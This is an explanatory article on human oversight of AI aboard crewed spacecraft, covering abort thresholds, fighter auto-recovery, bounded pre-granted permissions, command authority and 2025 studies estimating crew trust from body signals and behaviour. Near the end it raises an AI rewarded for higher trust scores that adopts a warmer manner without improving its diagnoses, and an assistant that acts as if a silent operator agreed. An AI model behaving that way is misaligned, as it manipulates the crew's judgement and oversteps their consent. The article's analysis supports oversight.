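An abort can also kill the crew. If the chance of that is 2%, and staying on a failing rocket would almost certainly kill them, the software should abort once the chance of a real failure exceeds about 2%. If it aborted whenever the chance of failure was 10%, nine out of ten of those aborts would be unnecessary, though each would still have been the safer choice. A crew on the way to Mars couldn't escape so quickly. NASA defines an abort as an early return to Earth, which could take months.

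Hobbs and Li distinguish three arrangements that fit these cases. With a human in the loop, the system does nothing until a person approves, which suits the carbon dioxide repair. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises, which suits an automatic hatch. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone after some initial guidance. The launch abort is closest to this, because the crew is present but can't react in time.

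### How fighter pilots came to accept an automatic rescue

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a run-time monitor for fighters, has one of the best records among systems that act first. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the F-35 version, in service since 2019, compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain and begins a recovery at the last instant. Pilots fly into the ground because they pass out, become disoriented, fixate on a target or have too much to do, and an override would not help them in any of these states.

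*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an F-16 pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright, and he survived. The squadron that tested Auto GCAS had lost a pilot and a photographer in 2001 in an F-16 without it, and its commander told Air Force Reserve Command that the system could have saved them.

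Developers had been working on the system since 1983 or earlier, but pilots did not welcome it at first. Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots, even though the system could save their lives. Pilots had reason to worry, because a system that takes the controls near the ground can spoil an attack or cause a crash.

A nuisance activation occurs when the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. Suppose one flight in 100,000 is about to end in a crash, and the system takes over needlessly on one flight in 1,000. There would be 100 nuisance activations for every rescue. A pilot who made 2,000 flights would experience about two nuisance activations and have only a 2% chance of ever needing the system. Even if the system prevented every crash, most pilots would only ever see it take over needlessly, and Hobbs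 and Li warn that people turn such systems off.

This is why the designers made the system wait until a pilot would normally have reacted. They also gave it a single response that pilots could easily understand, and took into account that some missions can tolerate more interruption than others. Test pilots' trust depended on how rarely the system interfered, whether it flew the recovery as they would have, and whether they could see it work in training.

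The Air Force slides also credit interviews and surveys of pilots, transparency and repeated redesign. Niedober (2014), who examined the engineers' side of the project, attributes its success partly to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots, and concludes that the way they designed and tested the system helped calibrate trust. All these measures coincided with news of pilots the system had saved, so we can't tell from the history which of them led people to trust the system.

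By the end of development testing in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the trials were independent, that record supports a claim of about 99.8% reliability under the conditions tested. The record doesn't show how often the system would take over needlessly in ordinary flying, which was what pilots feared.

Defence Blog notes that pilots also kept an override. The system acts without the pilot's permission, but a conscious pilot who knows better can stop it. A spacecraft could use the same arrangement for hatches and ventilation.

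It would be harder to copy for an AI that diagnoses unfamiliar faults, because that AI has no map of the danger and must choose among responses that could make things worse.

### Can a crew still take over after months in space?

A crew that overrules the system must also be able to operate the ship by hand. Moore and colleagues tested eight astronauts, all men, about a day after they returned from an average of 171 days on the space station. In a motion simulator, they drove along a twisting mountain road and slalomed between cones. They drove much worse than before the flight, and were worse at fine hand movements, sensing motion and doing two things at once. They had recovered within four days of landing.

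Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the decline, because 12 people on Earth had the same eight-month gap between sessions and didn't get similarly worse. Tiredness alone doesn't seem to explain it either, since nine others performed normally on the same tasks after 30 hours of sleep restriction.

The difficulty of doing two tasks at once matters most for an override, because a pilot who takes over a landing has to fly while working out what the automation got wrong. A Mars crew would have to do this within minutes of feeling gravity again, long before four days had passed. Martian gravity is about 38% of Earth's, which might make the change easier, but the astronauts in the study had already had about a day to recover. Even after Shuttle flights of a few weeks or less, one in five of the first 100 landings had a touchdown speed outside acceptable limits.

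NASA's *Simulating Manual Piloting for Moon Landings* describes a Johnson Space Center study called "Manual Crew Override of Vehicle Landing Following G-Transitions", meaning changes in gravity. Astronauts fly simulated landings near the Moon's south pole before, during and after their missions. The study began with the Crew-11 mission in 2025. Its coordinator, the neuroscientist Scott Wood, told NASA that astronauts must know when to take over even if many landing tasks are automated. Researchers plan to recruit seven astronauts from missions of up to 30 days, 14 from missions of at least 106 days, and a control group on the ground. They want to find out whether practice near the end of a flight helps. NASA has not yet reported results.

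One part of the study by McDonnell, Weiss and colleagues, *Supervisory Control with Dual Tasking in Post G-Transition Vehicle Landings*, tests judgement more than flying skill. In this tablet task, an astronaut watches an automated approach from an altitude of 1,200 metres and must redirect the lander if its target is at least 25 metres from the planned site or if there are obstacles there. At the same time, the astronaut has to keep four gauges within limits and respond to signals.

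The lander needs redirecting in 25 of the 30 scenarios. If each came up equally often, an astronaut who always redirected it would make the right choice 83% of the time without looking at the ground. The researchers do record the reason for each diversion, which should expose some needless ones. But real automation would probably be right far more often, and the crew would mostly need to leave it alone. A second set of scenarios, in which the automation was nearly always right, would test whether they do.

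### Authority granted in advance

On April 6, 2026, the Moon blocked Artemis II's radio link with Earth for about 40 minutes. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* records that Orion passed closest to the Moon during the blackout, about 6,500 km above the surface. NASA expected the blackout and had published its start time, so nothing scheduled during it needed Houston's approval. If a fault had occurred, the four astronauts and their software would have had to handle it alone until contact returned.

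The mission also lost contact unexpectedly. Shortly after an engine burn on the first day, the ground could not receive data from the crew or the spacecraft, though NASA confirmed that the problem was soon resolved. NASA also reported that the link from Orion to the ground dropped out during a change in data rate on the way home, about two hours before another burn. Controllers can't responsibly approve an action on a ship whose data they aren't receiving. A Mars crew would face these interruptions on top of the communication delay, which can make every exchange with Earth last longer than Artemis II's silence behind the Moon.

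Eurasia Review argues that people should therefore decide before contact is lost what a spacecraft may do on its own. Each permission would set out a purpose, limits, the conditions under which it ends, and the record the ship must keep. For a system that controls carbon dioxide, it might look like this:

- **Purpose:** Keep carbon dioxide below 6.0 mmHg.
- **Limits:** The system may start the backup scrubber and change fan speeds. It may not vent a module, shut off oxygen or draw on the emergency power reserve without the crew's approval.
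- **Expiry:** The permission ends if the two main sensors disagree, if the crew modifies the scrubber, or if anyone changes the software.
- **Record:** The system stores the sensor readings, the rule it applied, the software version and the power available, and the crew adds a reason for each override.

The limits on what the system can do without permission should follow from the comparison of times. The crew can easily reverse a change in fan speed but can't recover air vented into space. If the limits are too strict, the system will keep asking permission for trivial adjustments, and the crew may start approving requests without reading them.

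If the system's permission to act first lapsed after seven days, it would run out during a three-week blackout and could leave the cabin unprotected. Designers should tie expiry mainly to changes in the ship, and specify what simpler control takes over when a permission ends.

The record matters as soon as contact returns. The crew might, for example, remove a valve while mission control's command to open it is still on its way. Eurasia Review recommends that the ship and the ground compare what each has done before any important new command takes effect. Reviewers can use the same record months later to see whether the AI stayed within its limits and whether the crew had good reason to overrule it.

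### Who decides when the crew, the ground and the AI disagree?

The commander should make the final decision on any safety matter that can't wait for a reply from Earth. Mission control should decide matters that can wait, such as whether to give up one of the mission's goals to save spare parts. The AI should have no vote in these decisions. It should act only within the permissions people gave it before launch, which the commander can withdraw.

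Distance is one reason to give the commander's decisions priority over mission control's in an emergency. When Mars is farthest away, an order from Earth is based on data at least 44 minutes old by the time it arrives. In the slow carbon dioxide fault, the level would have risen by only about 0.2 mmHg in that time, so the order would still be sound, but with a 1 cm hole in the hull, a third of the air would have escaped. If there is time for a reply, the commander should ask for one and have a good reason before rejecting it, because mission control has far more specialists.

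She should also ask how controllers on the ground reached their view. If they consulted an identical copy of the ship's frozen model, its agreement with the AI aboard is almost no further evidence that the AI is right.

When the AI disagrees with an order, it should state its objection once, describe the likely harm and ask for confirmation. If the commander confirms, it should comply. For a few irreversible actions, such as opening both doors of an airlock, the ship could require two crew members to confirm, with a fallback in case only one is conscious.

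A commander can also become unfit to make decisions, for instance if bad air leaves her confused. The crew should agree before launch on how the others would decide that she is unfit and who would take over. The AI can report that her answers have become slow or inconsistent, but it should not be able to remove her from command, because it could then block an override by declaring her unfit.

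## Can trust be measured during a mission, and should the AI respond to it?

An AI that monitors a commander for signs of confusion could also estimate how much each crew member trusts it. Researchers hope such a system would explain itself more when trust is too low and hand work back to the crew when trust is too high. In 2025, teams at the University of Colorado and the University of California, Davis, reported estimating trust with moderate accuracy in laboratory tasks.

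Asking people how much they trust an AI works well enough in a laboratory, but it interrupts them. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, reduced the questionnaire to one slider and paused the task every 45 seconds for people to move it. At that rate, a crew with a 3 cm hole in the hull would have to stop ten times before the cabin pressure halved. Asking less often would miss sudden changes, such as a loss of trust after one bad recommendation.

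Astronauts also have trouble fitting in routine tests. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (Richardson et al., 2025) cites an experiment on the International Space Station that could not collect reaction tests and sleep records every day.

### Signals from the body and traces in behaviour

Sensors are one alternative. Electrodes and a chest belt record heartbeat and breathing, and electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Cameras in glasses track pupil size, blinks and gaze. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and near-infrared light can show changes in the brain's blood oxygen.

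None of these signals is specific to trust. A pulse can rise because of fear, effort or a loud alarm. High carbon dioxide makes people breathe faster, so a serious scrubber failure could change the readings even if the crew's trust in the AI stayed the same.

The other option is to look at what people do, such as how often they reject a recommendation or how long they take to accept one. In an earlier docking simulation with 15 people, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues timed how long each person took to choose a voltage setting after seeing an automated recommendation (*Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*). Behaviour alone gave poor estimates of trust. The estimates became accurate only when the researchers added information about the task or the person's background.

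### From a heartbeat to a trust score

Richardson and colleagues had ten people, mostly university students, look after a simulated life-support system for a space habitat. An automated assistant recommended a response to each fault, and it was wrong in four of each person's 15 trials. Participants earned a bonus for keeping the air within limits, so they had something to lose by following bad advice. After each trial, which lasted 50 to 95 seconds, they filled in the Jian scale, scored here from 12 to 84.

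The researchers turned the heart signal into part of a trust estimate in six steps:

1. Electrodes record the heart's voltage 2,000 times a second. For 20 seconds before each trial, the person sits still and looks at a cross on the screen.
2. Filters remove slow drift and interference from power lines, and software marks each heartbeat.
3. The computer calculates heart rate and several measures of how evenly the beats are spaced.
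4. Because resting heart rates differ, it produces 23 versions of each measure. One version subtracts the resting value from the value during the trial.
5. A statistical method called LASSO, which penalizes complicated models, picks out the measures that best predict the questionnaire scores. Breathing, skin and eye measures go through the same selection.
6. The final model multiplies each chosen measure by a weight and adds up the results.

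As an invented example, suppose a person's heart rate rises from 62 to 71 beats per minute and the model gives each extra beat a weight of −0.5. The trust estimate would fall by 4.5 points.

To test the model, the researchers set its weights using nine people and predicted the tenth person's scores, then repeated this for everyone. They report accuracy as Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

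The trust model scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its typical error was therefore √(1 − 0.58), or about 65%, of the error from guessing the average.

That is a useful improvement, but the test was easier than it should have been. Each left-out person's data had already been used to choose the measures in step 5, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also ran their method on random numbers, and the resulting model fitted far worse than the real one. This is only partly reassuring, because random numbers change completely from one trial to the next, while a person's pulse and skin conductance tend to stay similar. Among ten people, some bodily measure could easily be high by chance in those who trust the assistant most.

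The researchers call the model usable in real time because its measures don't depend on data from later trials. But they confirmed every heartbeat by eye, and they used filters that run forwards and backwards through a recording. A ship would need automatic cleaning that works as the data arrive. It would also need a resting measurement from an earlier quiet moment, since crew members can't know to sit still for 20 seconds before an unexpected alarm.

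### Do more sensors help?

Rindfuss and colleagues collected data from 12 people through six kinds of sensor, button clicks and background questionnaires. The participants supervised software that searched satellite data for troop movements. The software was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and its explanations were either terse or conversational. Over four days of testing, the participants gave 2,304 trust ratings.

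The model started with 680 measures and kept about 320 on average. On unseen trials from the same 12 people, its Q² was 0.64 and its typical error was 13% of the slider's length. The researchers report that predictions got worse when they left out all of one person's data, but not by how much. The model was also less accurate for people whose trust changed sharply, and an adaptive AI may most need to track these people.

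A version fitted to all the data included age and race as predictors. With only 12 participants, these predictors may do little more than identify individuals. A space agency would also find it hard to defend a system that estimated an astronaut's trust partly from race.

Rindfuss and colleagues accept that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors at work. They hope one or two would do almost as well.

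In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) estimated trust from brain activity alone. Ten students wore caps with 62 electrodes while supervising a simulated space station robot arm that put either 90% or 30% of its blocks in the right place. The students could report their trust at any time by moving a slider. The researchers built a separate model for each student, so they did not test whether a model would work on anyone new.

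They compared models based on the strength of activity in different brain regions with models based on how closely activity was synchronized between those regions. Synchronization usually worked better, but the gain was under 10% for four of the students. The largest gain, up to 67%, came from one student whose strength-based model was off by about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, judging by the differences and percentages in the paper. A model that always guessed 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5, so this gain mainly reflects how poorly the strength-based model performed.

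The models were also tested under easy conditions, because the researchers divided each student's data at random, so a model could be tested on a moment only seconds away from one it had been trained on. Each model used 30 measures, though one student had made only 66 trust reports.

### Estimating trust from behaviour alone

Huertas (2025), in *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a Colorado master's thesis, used no body sensors in the final model. It drew on 24 people who had done the same kind of life-support task. Huertas trained the model on 17 of them, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Leaving out two very small terms for how the assistant was set up, the trust formula is:

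trust ≈ 69.8 − 5.7 × (recommendations rejected) − 5.6 × (share of time on a secondary task) + 0.34 × (switches between displays)

A person who rejected one recommendation, spent 30% of the time on the secondary task and switched displays ten times would score about 66. With no rejections, the score would be about 71.

The estimates were off by an average of 8.75 points, compared with 18.19 for always guessing 48, the middle of the scale. But 48 is a weak baseline. The formula starts near 70, so most people probably gave ratings well above 48, and guessing the group's average would have come much closer.

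The formula's details suggest that behaviour is easy to misread as a sign of trust or distrust. The formula lowers the trust estimate for people who spend more time on the secondary task, whereas Rindfuss and colleagues expect people who trust a system to leave it alone and do other things. It also slightly raises the estimate for people who switch displays often, although frequent switching could look like checking out of suspicion. A ship's crew does hundreds of different tasks, and a pattern that holds in one may reverse in another.

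| Study | Task | People | Data used | How the researchers tested it | Accuracy for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | Life support | 10 | Heart, breathing, skin, eyes | On each person in turn, after using everyone's data to choose the measures | Q² of 0.58 |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | Satellite monitoring | 12 | The same, plus two brain sensors, clicks and background | On new trials from the same people | Q² of 0.64, lower for new people |
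| Bales and colleagues | Robot arm | 10 | EEG | On other moments from the same person | Varied widely between people |
| Huertas | Life support | 24 | Behaviour and the assistant's settings | On seven left-out people at a time | Average error of 8.75 on a scale from 12 to 84 |

The participants were mostly young adults, working for an hour or two at a time with little at stake. Months of weightlessness change the heart and circulation, so a model fitted to students on Earth might need refitting for each astronaut during the voyage, using the questionnaires it was meant to replace.

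### The estimates are only as good as the questionnaires

All four models learned to predict how people would rate their trust in the system. Better sensors can't correct a flaw in those ratings. If the wording of the Jian scale inflates ratings, a model trained on them will overestimate trust too.

The same people can also give different answers depending on how they are asked. Rindfuss and colleagues report that their slider and the Jian scale shared about 72% of their variation. In Bales and colleagues' study, some students seemed to move the slider back and forth while deciding, and models for students who made frequent, large changes tended to improve least.

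Researchers could train a model to predict whether someone is about to accept a wrong recommendation from the AI, instead of predicting their answers to a trust questionnaire. Even perfectly predicted answers would not show what the person is about to do. In a simulator, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they could check each prediction against what the person did.

### What would the AI do with the estimate?

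Richardson and colleagues suggest that a habitat's software could offer explanations when an operator's trust is low and take over tasks when workload is high. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a Purdue University dissertation, develops a similar idea for a decision aid that infers trust and workload and responds to both.

Huertas describes several new ways for the assistant to behave. In one, it would guide the operator through finding the fault and then offer three possible solutions. This should make people think harder, and Huertas expects it to lower trust in most cases, so it might suit a crew member who accepts everything the assistant suggests. In another, meant to reduce workload, the assistant starts with a vague warning. If the operator does nothing, it gives more detail and eventually acts as if the operator had agreed. On a ship, the assistant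 could then start a dangerous repair because a crew member was unconscious or distracted and didn't respond.

An AI that acted on current trust estimates would often respond to the wrong person or at the wrong time. If it stepped in whenever its estimate fell in the lowest tenth, actual trust would be outside the lowest tenth about half the time, assuming a Q² of 0.58 and that trust scores and errors follow bell curves. An unnecessary explanation does little harm when the crew isn't busy, but it could delay someone who is trying to close a valve.

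The AI's response may also have almost no effect on trust. Huertas calculated how much people's trust changed with the existing settings, which varied the assistant's authority and whether it explained itself. The largest difference was about 0.7 points on a scale from 12 to 84. The average error in the trust estimate was more than 12 times as large, so an AI would struggle to detect whether its adjustment had worked.

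### Does the team perform better?

None of the four 2025 studies tested whether a team does better when the AI adapts to trust. The Colorado laboratory had already built an assistant that changed its behaviour in response to live estimates of trust, workload and awareness of the situation. Huertas reports that these estimates had limited accuracy, possibly because the researchers had trained the model on data from people using an assistant that didn't adapt. The thesis gives no results on how well people did the task with the adaptive assistant.

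There is more evidence for adaptive automation in general. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined studies from industrial settings and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Those benefits may not come from measuring trust, since taking a routine job away from an overloaded operator could help however much the operator trusts the machine. Johnson also found that trust developed in a healthier way when people could see why the automation had changed and could quickly override it. A spacecraft designer could provide both features without any sensors.

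A fair test would compare an assistant that responds to estimated trust with one that responds only to workload, and with one that gives everyone the same good explanations. If the first did no better than the others, there would be little reason to measure trust in flight.

### Watching a crew that cannot leave

A Mars crew would live with the monitoring system for months, while workers on Earth can take off a sensor when they go home. The system's records could also affect who gets the next mission. Richardson and colleagues cite research in which construction workers were less willing to adopt wearable devices because they worried about sharing personal data with managers. Astronauts may object less because they are used to medical monitoring, but a record of how much they trust their equipment is closer to a record of their opinions than to medical data. The same signals could also reveal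 information about stress or illness that the crew's health-privacy rules are meant to protect.

Monitoring could also change the behaviour it measures. In Huertas's formula, each rejected recommendation lowers the trust score by 5.7 points. If an astronaut suspected that managers considered low scorers difficult, she might accept advice she doubted, and monitoring would then encourage the overtrust it was meant to prevent.

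Agencies could reduce the pressure by processing the signals on the device, deleting them within hours, withholding the scores from managers and letting each person switch the system off. But these protections would leave engineers with less data to check whether the estimates were wrong.

### Raising trust without deserving it

An AI that can measure trust can also learn how to increase it. In a pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people trusted a robot more when it interacted responsively, but their accuracy on the task did not reliably differ. If designers rewarded an AI for raising its estimate of the crew's trust, it could adopt a warmer manner instead of improving its diagnoses, because warmth is easier to achieve.

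This could happen without bad intentions. Huertas expects a mode with detailed explanations and visual aids to raise trust by making people feel supported "even if the system is occasionally wrong". But a crew member's trust ought to fall when she sees the AI make a mistake. If the assistant responded to every drop in trust with more reassurance, it would work against her judgement.

In another, more promising proposal from Huertas, the assistant would show the operator the simulated outcomes of accepting and rejecting a recommendation. That could expose a bad repair before anyone carried it out. However, Huertas assumes that the simulation always shows the correct outcome, even when the recommendation is wrong. On a real ship, the simulation could share the AI's mistaken diagnosis, just as a digital twin could.

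When a crew member's trust drops, the AI should first treat her doubt as possible evidence that it is wrong. It could recheck its sensors, ask what she has noticed and suggest a measurement that would settle the disagreement. Designers should reward the AI for trust that matches its reliability, never for a higher trust score.

Simulators on Earth are the best place to use trust sensors for now. In drills with planted errors, trainers could compare each astronaut's trust with the AI's accuracy and show them the results. During the voyage, the ship could keep a record, without electrodes, of which recommendations each astronaut accepted and which turned out to be right. The crew could review it together every few weeks.
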